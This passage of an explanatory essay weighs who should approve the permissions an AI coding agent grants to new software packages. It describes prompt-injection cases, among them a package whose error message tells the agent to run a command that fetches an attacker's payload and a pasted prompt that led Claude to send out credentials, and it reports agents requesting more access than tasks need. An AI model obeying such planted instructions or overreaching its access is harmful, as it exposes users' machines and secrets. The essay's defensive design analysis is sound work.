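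Other tests gave very different results. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 scenarios, such as restarting a service or cancelling a job, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Some risky actions never reached the reviewing model, which caught 30% of those that did. The test used an older model, and another model judged which actions were risky. Still, the gap between 89% and 30% suggests the catch rate depends heavily on how obvious the danger is.

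### Do narrow grants backfire?

Critics argue that narrow grants stall agents and teach people to approve prompts automatically. The failed tasks support the first complaint, and the testers who approved more dangerous commands as their sessions went on support the second. People may also give up on protection. Gusto, which Anthropic presents as a customer, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks. An owner who turns off a strict sandbox after repeated failed installations is worse off than one who keeps a looser sandbox on.

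Defenders of narrow grants reply that every approver makes mistakes, and that the damage a mistake does depends on what the agent could reach. For example, when a pasted prompt led Claude to send out an Anthropic employee's cloud credentials, only a limit on files or the network would have helped. Broad access also often goes unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite one analysis that found cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows.

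The critics' evidence is mainly about frequent small permission requests, while the defenders worry about broad standing access. Both problems are real, but an owner can avoid much of each by setting a boundary once. The boundary can freely allow changes that are easy to undo, such as edits on a separate branch, and tightly restrict access to secrets and outgoing connections, where a single mistake may be permanent. Most work then needs no prompt. Some tasks will still fail, as they did under the strict policy, so somebody has to be able to approve exceptions.

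### Who should approve a package's access?

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, rates several safeguards by their effects on security, autonomy, usability and delay:

| Safeguard | Security | Autonomy | Usability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Sandboxing | High | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |
| Rules about which tools an agent may use | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium |
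| Access tokens with limited rights | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |

These are Goel's judgments, not measurements. The high security rating for human approval depends on the approver paying attention, and Goel acknowledges that people tire of approving. Goel recommends combining safeguards, for example using a sandbox for everything and requiring human approval only for high-risk operations.

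For a new dependency, there are four candidates for the job of approver.

**The user** knows what the task is for but often sees only a command. Reehals describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security team that exploits this. A Python package fails on first use and displays an instruction for the agent to run a setup command. That command fetches text from the attacker's DNS record and runs it as a program, which gives the attacker control of the machine. The malicious code is not in the project or in the command, so a user could check every visible step and find nothing wrong.

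Fixed limits set by an administrator avoid approval fatigue, and a prompt can't override them. Anthropic recommends them where typical users lack the expertise to judge an exception. But such limits are coarse. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested them on office tasks at an invented company. Limits for each department removed 28% of the agents' access, weighted by risk. Adding a small model that predicted what each task needed raised this to 84%, but that figure includes access the model removed by mistake.

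**A second model** can evaluate each request separately, but it sometimes grants too little access or too much. Noyan's small model withheld necessary access in 21% of 100 test tasks and granted unnecessary access in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld necessary access in 11% and granted unnecessary access in 42%. Neither met the standard Noyan had set in advance for practical use. An attacker who can change the task description can also make such a model grant too much access.

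**The agent** has the most information about its task, but it may have read text that an attacker planted. Even without an attacker, it may request more access than it needs. In an experiment by Goel, an agent used the shell in 40% of runs where tools for reading and writing files would have been enough. Tu and Tu describe similar errors in frontier models. An agent can reasonably request access and give up access it no longer needs, but it shouldn't approve its own requests.

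A sensible division is for an administrator's rule to set the outer limits, a second model to handle routine requests within them, and the user to decide the few requests that would give new code lasting access. The researchers and companies that met in Singapore in 2026 to agree on safety priorities also divided responsibility for least privilege. Under their guidance, agent developers limit permissions to the current task, the organizations that deploy agents decide which actions need fresh authorization, and cloud providers supply isolated environments. The web shop's owner is both user and administrator and may never change a setting, so the vendor's defaults matter most there.

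### When the agent writes the policy

Suppose the agent has chosen `pdf-maker` and proposes this policy for it:

```yaml
package: pdf-maker
read: [shop/templates, shop/fonts, ~/]
write: [shop/invoices]
network: [fonts.pdf-maker.example]
reason: "Needs the home folder and font server to load fonts"
```

`~/` is the owner's home folder, which contains the SSH keys. The agent may have written this in good faith by copying the requirements from the package's README. The reason sounds plausible, and a reviewer who relies on it will probably approve. But the package's author wrote the README, and the policy is supposed to limit that author's code, so the explanation adds no independent evidence even though the agent has repeated it.

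Anthropic designed auto mode with this problem in mind, so the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the reviewer, and instructions planted in a README don't reach it directly. Including the withheld text also made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. The agent writes a policy file through a tool call, so the reviewer would see any explanation in the file. The harness should therefore remove the `reason` line and any comments before review.

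A reviewer can also misread the user's own words. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A reviewer could similarly mistake "Add PDF invoices" for consent to anything a PDF package requests.

A better source of evidence is an experiment. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, test whether a requested permission is necessary by taking it away. They designed the method for the instruction files that agents read in a project, but it could also work for a package's policy:

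1. Split the request into separate permissions. The example has five: three folders to read, one to write and one server.
2. Run the task with all five and test the result.
3. Restore the project to its original state and run the task again without one of the permissions. Do this once for each, which makes six runs in total.
4. If the task passes its tests both with and without a permission, and the sandbox really did allow less, the permission is unnecessary for that task.

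If the shop's project is inside the home folder, removing the permission to read the templates changes nothing because `~/` still covers them, so the test can't show whether the package needs them. Removing `~/` does reduce access, and the invoices still come out correctly because the templates and fonts have their own entries. The font server also turns out to be unnecessary, since the shop already has the fonts. The harness should then run the task with both `~/` and the font server removed, because the package might work without either one alone but still need one of them as a source of fonts. Once `~/` is gone, the harness can test the templates and fonts properly.

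The agent has to base the tests on the owner's request. If it based them on the package's documentation, a test might require a connection to the font server to pass.

Shi and colleagues flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in their evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones. On average, checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22. However, every test used the same task, renaming one function, which needs so little access that almost any request looks excessive. An invoice package that legitimately needs file access would be harder to judge.

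A package's author could also cheat by writing code that deliberately fails without the network. The experiment would then show that the package needs the connection, even though making a PDF may not. The approver should treat such a result as a reason to look for another package.

### What the owner should see

A list of 31 package names gives the owner almost nothing to judge. Most of the names would be unfamiliar, and the malicious Nx and Red Hat releases had genuine ones. The owner can more easily judge what the new code would be able to do:

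```text
Add pdf-maker 4.2.1 to create invoices?

This package and the 30 it brings could:
  see     the names and addresses on each invoice
  read    your invoice templates and fonts
  write   to the invoices folder, whose files customers open
  use     a compiler once, with the network off

They could not reach the internet, your passwords
or the customer database.

Removed, because the invoice tests pass without them:
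  reading your home folder
  connecting to fonts.pdf-maker.example
```

The harness should generate this message from the policy the sandbox enforces, without using any text from the agent or the package. The 31 names can be one click away. The message must also be true wherever the code will run, so if the live server doesn't confine the packages, the message has to list the customer database too.

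Nobody has tested whether people would judge such a message better than a command. The high rejection rate for plans is weak evidence that they would. Ferreira and colleagues found that few package updates need new permissions, so the message would at least appear rarely if the harness showed it only when access changes. If a new release of the text-padding helper requested internet access, the owner would see one new line in the message and could wonder why a package that adds spaces to text needs a connection.
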